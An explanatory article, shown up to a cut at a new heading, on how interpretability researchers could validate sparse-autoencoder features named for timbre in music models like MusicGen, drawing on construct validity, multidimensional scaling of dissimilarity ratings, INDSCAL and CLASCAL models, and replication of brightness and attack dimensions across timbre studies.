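# Testing whether a learned feature captures timbre and other perceptual concepts that have no clean definition

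## Learned features and a concept without a definition

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies a neural network's internals as well as its outputs to work out what the network has learned. A network turns every input into long lists of numbers, its activations, and computes its output from them. Much recent work looks for features, which are directions or single units in the activations that researchers propose stand for one thing, such as the French language, a C major chord or a bright sound. Researchers give each feature a name, and for some concepts anyone can check whether the name fits. This is much harder for timbre, the quality that makes a flute sound unlike a violin on the same note.

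In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) looked for features inside MusicGen, a neural network that generates music from a written prompt. They fed it clips from a collection of around 160,000, most of them about ten seconds long, and recorded activations at five depths in a small and a large version of the network. After they discarded features that were active in fewer than 1% or more than 25% of tracks, 4,697 remained. They named one of these by hand "Oscillating Bell-like Timbres", because the clips that activated it most contained bell-like tones with a beat or a waver in them. They named another "Taiko Drums".

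It is fairly clear how to check the drum feature's name, since someone knows or can find out which instruments are on a recording. The researchers report that the feature is also active on other low-pitched drums, so the name is a little too narrow. Nobody can look up whether a sound is bell-like, because that depends on who is listening and on how much like a bell a sound has to be.

### How researchers find features

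One tool is the probe, a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies the activations $h$ by a matrix of learned weights $W$, adds a learned constant $b$ and outputs $g(Wh + b)$, where $g$ either leaves the result unchanged (to predict a number) or turns it into probabilities (to predict a category). Training requires labelled examples, such as clips that people have marked as bright or dull, so a probe for brightness is at best as good as its labels.

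The bell-like feature came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no labels. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a model's activity as a few active features out of thousands. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, give the basic form:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

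Here $x$ is the list of activations at one place in the model. The encoder, with weights $W_E$ and constants $b_E$, turns it into $h$, a longer list with one number per feature, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. The decoder, with weights $W_D$ and constants $b_D$, uses $h$ to compute $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction for one feature.

Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}$. Its first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between the activations and the rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies $\|h\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $h$, by $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is zero, the SAE can leave thousands of features on at once. A very large $\lambda$ turns almost all of them off and makes the reconstruction poor. Researchers usually hold each column of $W_D$ to length one. *Understanding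 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that training could otherwise lower the penalty without turning any features off, by shrinking the numbers in $h$ and lengthening the columns to compensate.

Singh and colleagues used a variant that replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping only the $k$ largest numbers in $h$. For the bell-like feature, $k$ was 32, so at most 32 features were active in each step of about 20 milliseconds of music. Each activation was a list of 2,048 numbers, and the SAE had 32 times as many features (65,536).

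No term in this objective refers to bells, brightness or listeners. Training favours features that can reconstruct the activations with only a few active at a time, and a resulting feature may match a human concept, part of one, or a mixture of two. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (Lin and Xia, 2026) describes the usual practice with SAEs as matching single features to outside labels after training.

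### How they check the names

The matching normally starts from the inputs on which a feature is most active. Singh and colleagues took the ten top clips for each feature. They estimated that listening would take about 18 hours for one SAE, even if only 1% of its features were worth hearing, so they used software for most of the naming. A general-purpose language model that accepts audio proposed free-text labels, and a set of music classifiers supplied tags from fixed lists. Another model, CLAP, which compares sounds with text, then scored how well each label suited the clips. *AR&D* (2026) uses a similar method for language models that take sound as input. Software picks the most and least representative clips for each feature, captions the most representative ones and summarises the captions into a name.

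A stricter check is whether a feature's name predicts which new examples activate it. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use for text, a language model describes a feature from examples that activate it. The model then receives new passages, some that activate the feature and some that are random, and uses only the description to tell them apart. The feature's score is the share it gets right. This is better than reading the top examples because a vague or mistaken description can fail. But the score also depends on the judge, which has to decide whether each new passage fits the description. That is easy for "mentions of Paris", but for "bright timbre" a wrong prediction could mean that the name is wrong, or only that the judge draws the line between bright and dull somewhere else.

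Researchers can also start from the concept. In sparse probing, someone must first sort examples into those with the concept and those without it. Researchers then find the feature whose average activation differs most between the two groups and test how well that feature alone can separate them.

The need for an answer key is easiest to see in a case that has one. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault in which a feature for words starting with S is active on 95% of such words but inactive on an arbitrary 5%, because more specific features activate on those words instead. Researchers could find the fault because spelling determines which words start with S. If the bell-like feature had the same fault and stayed inactive on a sound, researchers could not tell from its activity whether it had missed a bell-like sound or the sound was not bell-like.

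Human judgments can stand in for the answer key, and Singh and colleagues collected some. Eighty participants each took ten features, heard three clips per feature, chose the candidate label that best described what the clips had in common and rated their confidence. Confidence averaged 3.96 out of 5 for the classifiers' tags and 3.19 for the language model's labels. These ratings are somewhat encouraging, but the study cannot show whether two people would have chosen the same label, because forty people covered 400 features for each method, or one listener per feature. Barez and colleagues list such agreement among the things an evaluation should measure. The participants also judged only what a feature's example clips shared, so their ratings don't test whether the feature stays inactive on other clips with the same quality.

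### What timbre is

The standard definition, ASA Standards' *timbre*, from the terminology of the Acoustical Society of America, works by exclusion. Timbre is the attribute of hearing that lets a listener judge two sounds dissimilar when they match in pitch, loudness, duration and position in space. An older American standard mentioned only pitch and loudness. Siedenburg and McAdams (2017) note in *Four Distinctions for the Auditory "Wastebasket" of Timbre* that articles often open by quoting the definition and then listing its shortcomings. The main one is that it leaves out what timbre consists of, and *Music in Our Ears* describes timbre as "everything else" that remains after the other attributes are removed.

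Timbre covers many qualities. McAdams (2019), in *The Perceptual Representation of Timbre*, mentions brightness (a muted trumpet against a mellow horn), roughness (a growling tenor saxophone), the sharpness of the attack, the hollowness of a clarinet and the inharmonicity of tubular bells, whose partial tones do not form a simple series. A feature labeled only "timbre" could stand for any of these. McAdams also insists that timbre is a perceptual property and not a physical one, although it depends heavily on the physics. The standard definition also makes timbre perceptual, because it rests on what a listener can judge.

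*A Comparison of Approaches to Timbre Descriptors in Music Information Retrieval* (Siedenburg, Fujinaga and McAdams, 2016) separates two senses of timbre, which are sound quality, or the "colour" of a sound, and source identity, or what produced it. Judgments of source identity can be wrong. A listener who takes an oboe for a trumpet has made a mistake, and researchers can check the answer against the instrument that was recorded. They can therefore grade people and machines on the same scale. Siedenburg and colleagues describe a recogniser from 1999 that named about 75% of instruments correctly, which was better than human listeners, though the listeners did better at naming the instrument's family. Judgments of quality, such as finding the oboe brighter than the trumpet, have no correct answer to grade against. Researchers can only study quality by asking people for judgments, for instance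 a dissimilarity rating, which is a listener's number for how different two sounds seem. Multidimensional scaling can turn many such ratings into a map of the sounds.

A single sound can also change in quality while its source stays recognisable. A clarinet heard through a cheap telephone speaker is still recognisably a clarinet, though its colour has changed a good deal. *Acoustic and Categorical Dissimilarity of Musical Timbre* makes the general point that a listener can keep the same idea of the source despite drastic changes in the signal. The label "Oscillating Bell-like Timbres" falls somewhere between naming a source and naming a quality. When the feature activates on a synthesiser tone that rings like a bell, the activation is correct if the label describes quality, but an error if it describes the source, since there was no bell.

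Researchers who would rather not depend on listeners can compute acoustic descriptors, numbers taken from the sound signal itself. The spectral centroid is the amplitude-weighted mean frequency of a sound. For partial tones with frequencies $f_i$ and amplitudes $a_i$ it is

$$C = \frac{\sum_i f_i a_i}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

A note with partials at 200, 400 and 600 Hz and amplitudes of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 has a centroid of about 314 Hz. Reversing the amplitudes, so that the highest partial is the strongest, raises the centroid to about 486 Hz without changing the pitch. Listeners would normally find the second version brighter, which is why researchers commonly link the centroid to brightness.

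Attack time is how long a sound takes to rise from its onset to its maximum level. It is short for a plucked violin string and longer for a clarinet note that the player eases into. Spectral flux is how much a sound's spectrum changes over its duration. A steady organ tone has very little, and a sustained brass note has more if the player moves a mute in and out of the bell. With fixed settings, a computer will return the same three numbers for a recording every time, which no panel of listeners will do, but this consistency doesn't establish that the numbers capture what the panel hears.

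### Evidence for something with no single test

Psychologists have faced the same problem with attributes such as anxiety, where no single external fact can serve as a check on a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed construct validity for such attributes. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, summarise it as the question of whether a pattern of evidence supports reading the scores as measures of a theoretical attribute, the construct. On this view, validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, so the same test can be valid under one interpretation and invalid under another. This approach also suits learned features, where the evidence must support interpreting the activations as "bright timbre".

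Convergent evidence is agreement between measures that should agree. For example, a brightness feature should become more active as listeners' brightness ratings rise, including on instruments that weren't used to name the feature. Discriminant evidence is the lack of a relation between measures that should be unrelated, so the same feature should not become more active just because a sound is louder or higher in pitch.

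Ordinary recordings are poorly suited to the discriminant half of the test. McAdams writes that timbre varies together with pitch and playing effort in all musical sound sources. Blowing a trumpet harder makes the note both louder and brighter, so a feature that tracks only loudness will agree quite well with brightness ratings of trumpet notes.

Concepts with a firmer structure allow more tests. Lin and Xia shift recordings up by a semitone, which turns a C major chord into a C sharp major chord, and look for features that follow one another in the same order. Someone who has named one feature in such a ring can work out what the others should be called. They treat concepts like instrumentation as unchanged by the shift. Transposition therefore provides little more than a discriminant test for a timbre feature, and an imperfect one, because shifting a recording's pitch can also shift its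 spectrum.

Peh and colleagues also cite two threats to construct validity that the psychologist Samuel Messick named in 1995. Construct under-representation means that the measure leaves out part of the construct. A feature that follows only the spectral centroid would under-represent timbre, which also includes attack, roughness and other qualities, though "brightness" might be a good label for it. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores depend on something other than the construct. This may be true of a feature that Singh and colleagues call "Romantic Poppy MIDI Piano", which appears to depend on rigid timing and compressed dynamics. These are by-products of how people make such recordings and tend to occur together with the style. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar problem in evaluations of whole models. The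 underlying "capabilities" that researchers extract from benchmark scores with the statistical methods of social science are often a proxy for model size.

### Three claims behind one label

A researcher who writes "bright timbre" next to a feature may be claiming any of three things, and they need different evidence.

The acoustic claim is that the feature tracks a property of the signal, such as the spectral centroid. This can be tested computationally on a varied set of sounds, without listeners. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) worked at this acoustic level, using the centroid as what they called a simplified proxy for timbre.

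The perceptual claim is that the feature tracks what listeners hear, so evidence for it has to include listeners' judgments and any disagreement among them. The acoustic claim can hold without it, since a change in centroid too small for anyone to notice will still change the value of a feature that follows the centroid exactly. Conversely, if people judge brightness from several properties at once, a feature could follow their judgments closely without matching any single descriptor.

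The claim about use is that the model relies on the feature as listeners rely on brightness, for instance to tell one instrument from another. Correlation cannot establish this because, as Barez and colleagues point out, activations can contain information that later stages of a network never use. A probe may read brightness perfectly from a layer where that information has no effect on the output. For this reason, they define a feature more strictly than is common, requiring its activity to be causally relevant to the concept as well as predictive of it. The natural test is steering, which means changing a feature's activity and observing how the model's output changes. Even a clear change would not show that the model uses the feature as listeners use brightness. A music generator might, for example, use a brightness feature to keep a piece's recording quality consistent, which few listeners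 have in mind when they call a trumpet bright.

The name "Oscillating Bell-like Timbres" is mostly a perceptual claim, based on what a few researchers heard in a small number of clips. The "oscillating" part could easily become an acoustic claim, because the rate and depth of a beat in a sound are measurable, and anyone with the feature's activations could check whether they track those measurements. "Bell-like" has no obvious acoustic measure, so testing it means asking listeners which sounds resemble one another.

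## How similarity ratings become a timbre space

Since about 1970, psychologists have systematically collected listeners' ratings of how much sounds differ in timbre. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns these ratings into a timbre space, a map on which sounds rated as similar lie close together. Researchers then try to identify what each axis represents, such as brightness. These axes are the closest thing to a ground truth for a timbre feature, so it matters how much they depend on the listeners' ratings and how much on the researchers' choices.

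### Collecting the ratings

McAdams, Winsberg and colleagues (1995), in *Perceptual scaling of synthesized musical timbres*, ran a fairly typical experiment on a larger scale than usual. They used 18 synthesiser sounds, of which twelve imitated ordinary instruments and six were hybrids, such as the "trumpar" (trumpet and guitar) and the "vibrone" (vibraphone and trombone).

The researchers first had to remove every difference except timbre, because a listener who hears one loud and one soft sound will base the rating partly on loudness. All 18 sounds were the E flat above middle C. Two of the researchers matched loudness and apparent duration by ear, first separately and then together to settle disagreements. The matched sounds seemed equally long, but their measured durations ranged from 495 to 1,096 milliseconds.

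There are $n(n-1)/2$ different pairs of $n$ sounds, so 18 sounds make 153 pairs. Each listener heard all 18 sounds to learn their range, practised on 15 pairs, and then rated every pair from 1 (very similar) to 9 (very dissimilar), replaying a pair as often as they liked. This took 30 to 45 minutes. Fifty sounds would make 1,225 pairs and take four to six hours at the same pace, which is why timbre spaces tend to contain about twenty sounds. McAdams mentions that studies can include more sounds if each listener rates only some of the pairs and the analysis combines several people's ratings.

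Nobody told the listeners what to listen for. This is the method's main advantage, because answers to a question about "brightness" would depend on what each person takes the word to mean.

The researchers recruited 98 people, from professional musicians to people with almost no training, and checked whether each person's ratings correlated with anyone else's. They dropped ten. One was a music student whose ratings were negatively correlated with most others', probably because she had reversed the scale. The other nine were nonmusicians, almost a third of the nonmusicians in the study. Some of them may have misunderstood the task, but this check would also exclude anyone who heard the sounds in an unusual way, so the map describes only people whose ratings already broadly agreed.

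### Fitting the map

MDS gives each sound a position and adjusts the positions until the distances between them match the ratings as well as possible. In the basic version, the distance between sounds $i$ and $j$ is the ordinary straight-line distance,

$$\delta_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{D} (x_{id} - x_{jd})^2},$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions and $x_{id}$ is the position of sound $i$ on dimension $d$. The usual measure of misfit is stress. NCSS's *Multidimensional Scaling*, a manual for statistical software, gives it as

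$$\text{stress} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum (y_{ij} - \delta_{ij})^2}{\sum y_{ij}^2}},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the dissimilarity that listeners reported and both sums run over all pairs. A stress of zero means that the map reproduces every rating exactly.

Three sounds, A, B and C, with dissimilarities AB = 3, AC = 4 and BC = 5 cannot be placed on a line without changing some of these distances. The best fit puts A between B and C, with AB = 2.33, AC = 3.33 and BC = 5.67. Each distance is wrong by 0.67, and the stress is 0.16. In a plane, the sounds form a right-angled triangle with exactly the original distances, so the stress is zero.

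Adding a dimension never makes the best fit worse, so low stress alone is no reason to add one. Joseph Kruskal, who introduced the measure in 1964, suggested from experience that 0.2 was poor, 0.1 fair and 0.05 good, though NCSS notes that later writers warn against fixed cut-offs. Researchers also plot stress against the number of dimensions and stop at the bend, or elbow, after which more dimensions improve the fit only slightly. According to McAdams and colleagues, real data rarely show a clear elbow, so they used a statistical criterion instead, but they ultimately didn't follow its result.

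### Which axes are real

If A is at (0, 0), B at (3, 0) and C at (0, 4), the distances are 3, 4 and 5, as required. B differs from A only along the first axis, and C only along the second. A researcher might conclude that B is brighter than A but has the same attack, and that C has a different attack from A but is just as bright.

Rotating the whole map by 45 degrees around A moves B to about (2.12, 2.12) and C to about (−2.83, 2.83). The distances are still 3, 4 and 5, but B and C now both differ from A on both axes. The mirror image of the original map, with B at (−3, 0), also fits the ratings. Rotating or reflecting a map changes the coordinates but not the distances, and the ratings constrain only the distances. The ratings therefore determine the triangle, but not which directions across it correspond to anything the listener heard.

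This matters a good deal for checking features. Suppose that a feature's activity is 0 on A, 3 on B and 0 on C. Its correlation with the first axis of the original map is perfect. After the turn, its correlations with the two axes are 0.82 and 0.28, although neither the feature nor the listener has changed. (Three sounds are far too few for a real test, but the same thing happens with twenty.)

A second listener can settle the matter. Suppose this person cares more about whatever the first axis stands for, so that squared differences along it count double. Their distances are

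$$AB = \sqrt{2 \cdot 3^2} \approx 4.24, \quad AC = \sqrt{4^2} = 4, \quad BC = \sqrt{2 \cdot 3^2 + 4^2} \approx 5.83.$$

Weights of 2 and 1 fit these numbers exactly on the original map, but no weights fit them on the turned map. There, A and B have a squared difference of 4.5 on each axis, so their squared distance is $4.5(w_1 + w_2)$. This must equal 18, so the weights must add up to 4. But A and C have a squared difference of 8 on each axis, so $8(w_1 + w_2)$ must equal 16, and the weights must add up to 2.

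The same trouble arises at other angles. If the map turns through an angle $\theta$, fitting all three distances requires

$$(w_1 - w_2)\sin\theta\cos\theta = 0.$$

Equal weights would lengthen AB and AC by the same factor, but only AB has grown, so the two weights must differ. This means $\sin\theta\cos\theta$ must be zero, which allows only quarter turns. These swap or flip the axes without creating new ones.

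This kind of weighting is the basis of INDSCAL (individual differences scaling), which J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang made widely known in 1970. Willem Heiser, in a 2016 commentary for the Psychometric Society, explains that researchers had usually averaged everyone's ratings first and treated the differences between people as random variation. INDSCAL uses one map for everyone and stretches or shrinks each axis for each person by the square root of that person's weight on it. On the second listener's map, B is at 4.24 instead of 3. A person with a weight of zero on an axis ignores it.

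INDSCAL's axes are therefore the directions along which listeners differ in emphasis, which is a good reason to think the axes are meaningful if two conditions hold. First, listeners must differ along common axes. If they emphasised different mixtures of brightness and attack, the model would still return axes, but these would be a compromise between the mixtures. Second, enough listeners must differ, because those who weight all the dimensions equally are compatible with any rotation. In the 1995 experiment, 50 of the 84 people whom McAdams and colleagues could classify weighted the dimensions roughly equally, so the other 34 largely determined where the axes pointed.

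### Qualities that belong to one sound

Some sounds stand out for a reason that has nothing to do with the shared dimensions. A synthesised harpsichord note may end in a clunk that no other sound in the set has. Extended MDS models handle this with a specificity for each sound, an amount that increases its distance from all the others. The CLASCAL model combines specificities with weights. It also sorts listeners into latent classes, groups that the program infers from the ratings (five in the 1995 experiment), and gives each class a single set of weights. For class $c$, the distance between sounds $i$ and $j$ is

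$$\delta_{ijc} = \sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{D} w_{cd}(x_{id} - x_{jd})^2 + v_c(s_i + s_j)}.$$

The sum is the weighted distance from before, where $w_{cd}$ is the weight that class $c$ gives to dimension $d$. The specificities of the two sounds are $s_i$ and $s_j$, and $v_c$ is the weight that class $c$ gives to specificities as a whole. A sound's specificity is equivalent to the square of its position on an extra axis where all other sounds are at zero. Bernier-Robert (2023), in *Timbre Space*, suggests picturing specificities as branches sticking out of the map.

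The older models follow from this formula by fixing some of its terms:

| Model | Dimension weights | Specificities | What fixes the axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic MDS | all 1 | all 0 | nothing |
| EXSCAL | all 1 | one per sound, with $v_c = 1$ | nothing |
| INDSCAL | one set per listener | all 0 | differences between listeners |
| CLASCAL | one set per class | one per sound, with $v_c$ for each class | differences between classes |

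Assigning weights to classes of listeners instead of to individuals reduces the number of weights. With three dimensions plus specificities, five classes need 20 weights, while 88 individual listeners would need 352.

Giving C a specificity of 9 in the first listener's triangle leaves AB at 3 but increases AC from 4 to $\sqrt{16 + 9} = 5$ and BC from 5 to $\sqrt{25 + 9} \approx 5.83$. A map without specificities that puts C at (0, 5) gives the same distances, so with only three sounds, nobody could tell whether C has a clunk of its own or lies further along the second axis. More sounds help to separate the two explanations, but with real, noisy ratings, several combinations of dimensions and specificities may fit about equally well.

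### Three timbre spaces

John Grey's 1977 study produced the most cited timbre space, according to McAdams. Grey used simplified resyntheses of 16 recorded notes from blown and bowed instruments, including two oboes, three saxophone notes and a cello bowed in three ways. The listeners were musicians, and INDSCAL gave three dimensions from their ratings. One ran from mellow sounds such as the French horn to bright or nasal ones such as the oboe. Another reflected how much the spectrum fluctuated during the note and whether the harmonics started together. The last seemed to depend on attack transients, the faint noisy components at the start of many notes.

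These were Grey's interpretations of where the sounds lay. He and John Gordon soon supported the first one numerically, finding a correlation of 0.94 between positions on the brightness dimension and a spectral centroid computed from a model of loudness.

Carol Krumhansl's 1989 study used 21 synthesised sounds, including all 18 from the 1995 experiment, and nine musicians on the staff of IRCAM, a music research institute in Paris. Donnadieu reports in *Mental Representation of the Timbre of Complex Sounds* (2007) that the EXSCAL solution had three dimensions and that about 60% of the sounds had specificities above zero. Specificities were high for the harpsichord, the clarinet and some of the hybrids.

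EXSCAL has no listener weights, so it cannot determine the orientation of its axes. McAdams and colleagues report that Suzanne Winsberg, who analysed the data, found that weights improved the fit only slightly and left them out of the final model. She then rotated that model to line up with the weighted one. The orientation of this well-known space therefore depends on fairly small differences among nine people.

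Krumhansl named the axes temporal envelope, spectral envelope and spectral flux after looking at which sounds lay at either end of each. When Jochen Krimphoff and colleagues later measured the sounds, the first two names fit very well, but the third did not. The logarithm of the attack time correlated at 0.94 with the temporal axis, and the spectral centroid at 0.94 with the spectral envelope axis. Donnadieu recounts that Krimphoff tried several measures of change over time for the third axis, and the best correlated at only 0.59, which explains 34% of the variance. Spectral irregularity, which is how jagged the spectrum is from one harmonic to the next, correlated at 0.85. A clarinet has a jagged spectrum because its odd harmonics are much stronger than its even ones, and the spectrum would be jagged even if the note never changed. Anyone who had used Krumhansl's third axis to confirm a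 "spectral flux" feature would have been checking it against the wrong quality.

For their own 18 sounds and the remaining 88 listeners, McAdams and colleagues chose between models with the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\mathrm{BIC} = -2\log L + \nu \log N,$$

where $L$ is the likelihood (how probable the ratings are under the model), $\nu$ is the number of free parameters and $N$ is the number of ratings. Lower is better. There were 13,464 ratings, so each extra parameter had to earn its place by reducing the first term by about 9.5 points. The best score, 42,716, went to a model with six dimensions and no specificities. A model with three dimensions and specificities scored 42,835.

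The researchers chose the second model, calling it a "close contender" whose dimensions were easier to interpret. The gap in BIC was much larger than that description suggests. It was 119 points, and people who use BIC commonly treat a gap of ten as strong evidence. The AIC, which has a lighter penalty per parameter, favoured a model with no map, only average ratings for each pair. The researchers took this as a sign that the data were noisy.

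In the chosen space, the logarithm of attack time correlated with the first dimension at −0.94 and the spectral centroid correlated with the second at −0.94, so each accounted for 88% of the variance along its dimension. The minus signs are arbitrary, because any axis can be flipped. Spectral flux correlated with the third dimension at 0.54, accounting for 29% of the variance.

Preferring a space that people can interpret was reasonable, but the high correlations are somewhat less impressive because they were part of the reason for choosing it. The paper also gives results for the rejected models. In the six-dimensional space, attack time still had a correlation of −0.94 with one dimension, while the centroid correlated with two, at −0.74 and −0.75. In a three-dimensional space without specificities, the centroid's correlation fell to 0.79 and that of flux to 0.27. The attack dimension therefore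 looks robust in these data. Listeners clearly responded to something related to the centroid as well, but whether brightness forms a single dimension depends on the model. The evidence for the flux dimension is weak throughout. With 18 sounds, a correlation of 0.54 has a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant after correcting for the twelve correlations between the four descriptors and three dimensions.

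The specificities were largest for the clarinet and the vibrone, at 6.4 each, and zero for the guitar and a hybrid of oboe and harpsichord. The researchers listened for what might explain them and heard a hollow tone in the clarinet, a "wobbly double attack" in the vibrone and a clunk at the end of the harpsichord. They heard nothing remarkable in the trumpet, which had a specificity of 2.7. They listened informally and already knew the values, so their impressions are suggestions at most. Unfamiliarity doesn't seem to explain the specificities, since the piano scored 4.2 and the hybrids scored no higher on average than the imitations.

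Specificities are easy to overlook when someone compares a feature with a timbre space, because they do not appear on the axes. If a set of sounds contained one bell, its ringing quality would probably show up as a specificity. A feature that responded only to that quality might correlate poorly with every dimension and still match something listeners heard.

### What the map takes for granted

A timbre space treats dissimilarity as distance, but distances must follow rules that human judgments may not follow. Tversky (1977) raised this objection in *Features of Similarity*. Distance is symmetric, but people say that an ellipse is like a circle more readily than that a circle is like an ellipse, and they rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, so two things close to a third cannot be very far from each other. Yet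 Jamaica resembles Cuba because it is nearby, and Cuba resembled Russia because of its politics, while Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all. Everything is also at distance zero from itself, but people recognise some identical pairs as identical more often than others.

Most timbre experiments could not detect such failures. In the 1995 study, each listener heard each pair once, in a random order, and no sound was paired with itself. The program also takes a single number per pair, so any effect of order becomes noise. Violations of the triangle inequality are hard to prove even in principle. Ratings of 2, 2 and 8 violate it, but a rating scale has no natural zero, so we can add 4 to each rating, and 6, 6 and 12 just satisfy it.

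Tversky proposed replacing distance with a comparison of features, in his case qualities that an object has or lacks. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features of objects $a$ and $b$, their similarity is

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A),$$

where $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is. Features that the objects share increase similarity, and features that only one of them has reduce it. The numbers $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ say how much each part counts, and similarity can be asymmetric whenever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ.

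It is unclear how damaging this is for timbre. Tversky's criticism was mainly about things like faces and countries, and he noted that many writers think dimensions suit colours and tones. That seems right for attack and brightness, which vary by degree, but less convincing for a quality like "bell-like". Specificities partly accommodate Tversky's view, but they can only increase the distance between sounds. If two sounds both ring like bells, giving each a specificity for ringing would move them further apart, even though listeners would presumably hear the ringing as something they share. The model can represent the ringing as shared only by using a whole dimension for it.

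The models also assume that all listeners use the same dimensions and differ only in how much weight they give each one. If one person attends to something that nobody else notices, the models treat its effect on the ratings as noise. The dimensions also don't cover every aspect of timbre. McAdams points out that listeners presumably attend to whatever varies among the sounds they are rating, so a quality that is the same in every sound cannot produce a dimension.

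The last step, naming the axes, most resembles naming a learned feature and has the same weakness. Bernier-Robert compares timbre spaces with the Munsell colour system, which locates any colour by its hue, purity and lightness. But the Munsell axes have known meanings, whereas timbre researchers have to work out what their axes stand for from correlations with descriptors, which often correlate with each other. In the 1995 sounds, attack time had a correlation of 0.82 with how long a note stayed within 3 decibels of its peak, because plucked and struck notes both start abruptly and begin to fade at once. This duration also correlated with the first dimension, at −0.82. The dimension might stand for attack, for sustain, or for a listener's impression that something was struck rather than blown. To decide between these names, researchers would need sounds in which the properties vary separately,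 or would need to change one property at a time, as Grey and Gordon did when they exchanged spectra between pairs of Grey's sounds. More ratings of the same 18 sounds would not help much.

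## Which timbre dimensions replicate across studies

A timbre space comes from one set of sounds and one group of listeners. If its axes reflect how people hear timbre in general, similar axes should appear when researchers reanalyse the same ratings, play the same sounds to new people, or use different sounds. Researchers have tried all three, and brightness and attack have replicated much more consistently than any proposed third axis.

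### Refitting old ratings

The broadest check is *Learning metrics on spectrotemporal modulations reveals the perception of musical instrument timbre* (Thoret, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2020), which reanalysed 17 datasets of dissimilarity ratings published between 1977 and 2016 and found the original results "only partially replicable". *On the Robustness of Musical Timbre Perception Models* (Pascal and Lagrange, 2024) uses the same datasets and reports that multidimensional scaling (MDS) involves arbitrary choices that make results hard to reproduce, and that only two of the many proposed descriptors correlate with the MDS dimensions. These two are almost certainly the spectral centroid and attack time, which also recur in most of the other comparisons.

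Thirteen of the 17 datasets come from four publications, so they do not amount to 17 independent tests. One publication used the same instruments on three different notes. Another used whole notes, their onsets alone, and the notes with their onsets removed, and nobody would expect clips without onsets to produce a normal attack dimension.

Pascal and Lagrange also describe the ratings as averages over all participants. Averaging removes the differences between listeners that INDSCAL and CLASCAL need to determine the direction of the axes. If Thoret and colleagues also used averages, some axes may have failed to replicate because of the averaging, not because listeners heard the sounds differently.

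Thoret and colleagues also fitted distance measures directly to the sounds and concluded that timbre has both generic and experiment-specific acoustic correlates. This would explain partial replication, because some axes would reappear in most studies and others only with particular sets of sounds.

### Three well-known spaces side by side

Siddiq, Reuter and Czedik-Eysenberg (2014), in *Kein Raum für Klangfarben* ("No Space for Timbres"), compared the spaces of Grey, Krumhansl, and McAdams and colleagues. They rescaled every axis so that its two most distant sounds were 100 points apart, and then looked up where each study had placed the same instrument. They printed the results for three instruments:

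| Axis | Study | Bassoon | Strings | Trombone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal envelope | Grey | 54 | 90 | 67 |
| | Krumhansl | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| | McAdams | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Spectral flux | Grey | 99 | 20 | 91 |
| | Krumhansl | 37 | 63 | 100 |
| | McAdams | 14 | 80 | 29 |
| Spectral envelope | Grey | 66 | 65 | 0 |
| | Krumhansl | 16 | 21 | 100 |
| | McAdams | 82 | 73 | 12 |

The researchers concluded that timbre spaces are neither comparable nor generalisable. The most striking disagreement is between Krumhansl and McAdams, because the two studies shared their synthesised sounds. The trombone is at 100 on the spectral axis in one study and at 12 in the other.

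However, the direction of an MDS axis is arbitrary, so Krumhansl's spectral axis can be reversed by subtracting each position from 100. This turns 16, 21 and 100 into 84, 79 and 0. McAdams's positions are 82, 73 and 12, so the largest remaining difference is 12 points. The reversal is legitimate because both studies used the same sounds, so the end with the trombone must be the dull end in both.

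The temporal axes of these two studies already agree to within 13 points. This is weak evidence, since bassoon, strings and trombone are all sustained sounds and should be close together. On the flux axis, Krumhansl's positions are 37, 63 and 100, and McAdams's are 14, 80 and 29. Reversing Krumhansl's axis gives 63, 37 and 0, which is no closer. The two studies therefore still disagree on flux, probably because the name covers two different things. Krimphoff found that Krumhansl's third axis followed the jaggedness of the spectrum much more closely than any change over time.

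This check covers only three instruments, and the orders from two studies would match or be exactly reversed one time in three by chance. A proper check would use all 18 shared sounds.

Grey's space is harder to compare. Its spectral positions (66, 65 and 0) resemble McAdams's without any reversal, but this may be a coincidence. As McAdams notes, Grey's trombone was muted, which normally makes a brass instrument brighter, whereas the synthesised trombone was one of the dullest sounds in the 1995 set. So the two trombones may well be at opposite ends of the brightness range.

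Rescaling also makes a sound's position depend on the other sounds in the set. Suppose attack times range from 20 to 80 milliseconds, and we rescale their logarithms to run from 0 to 100. A sound with an attack of 40 milliseconds is at 50. If we add a vibraphone with an attack of 5 milliseconds, the same sound moves to 75. Grey used only blown and bowed instruments, while the other two studies included plucked and struck ones, so Grey's temporal positions would differ from theirs even if every listener heard attack in the same way.

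Siddiq and colleagues also measured Grey's 16 sounds with MIRtoolbox, a standard software package for audio descriptors. Spectral centroid correlated at 0.87 with Grey's first dimension, attack time at 0.05 with the second, and spectral flux at 0.53 with the third. The descriptors could not account for the positions of six of the sounds, including the flute and both clarinets, in Grey's space.

The 0.87 supports the brightness axis well. Grey and Gordon reported a slightly higher 0.94, but their centroid came from a model of loudness. The 0.05 may not count against the attack dimension, because Siddiq and colleagues compared attack time with the second axis of Grey's space, and on McAdams's reading attack belongs to the third.

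### Mixing the sounds together

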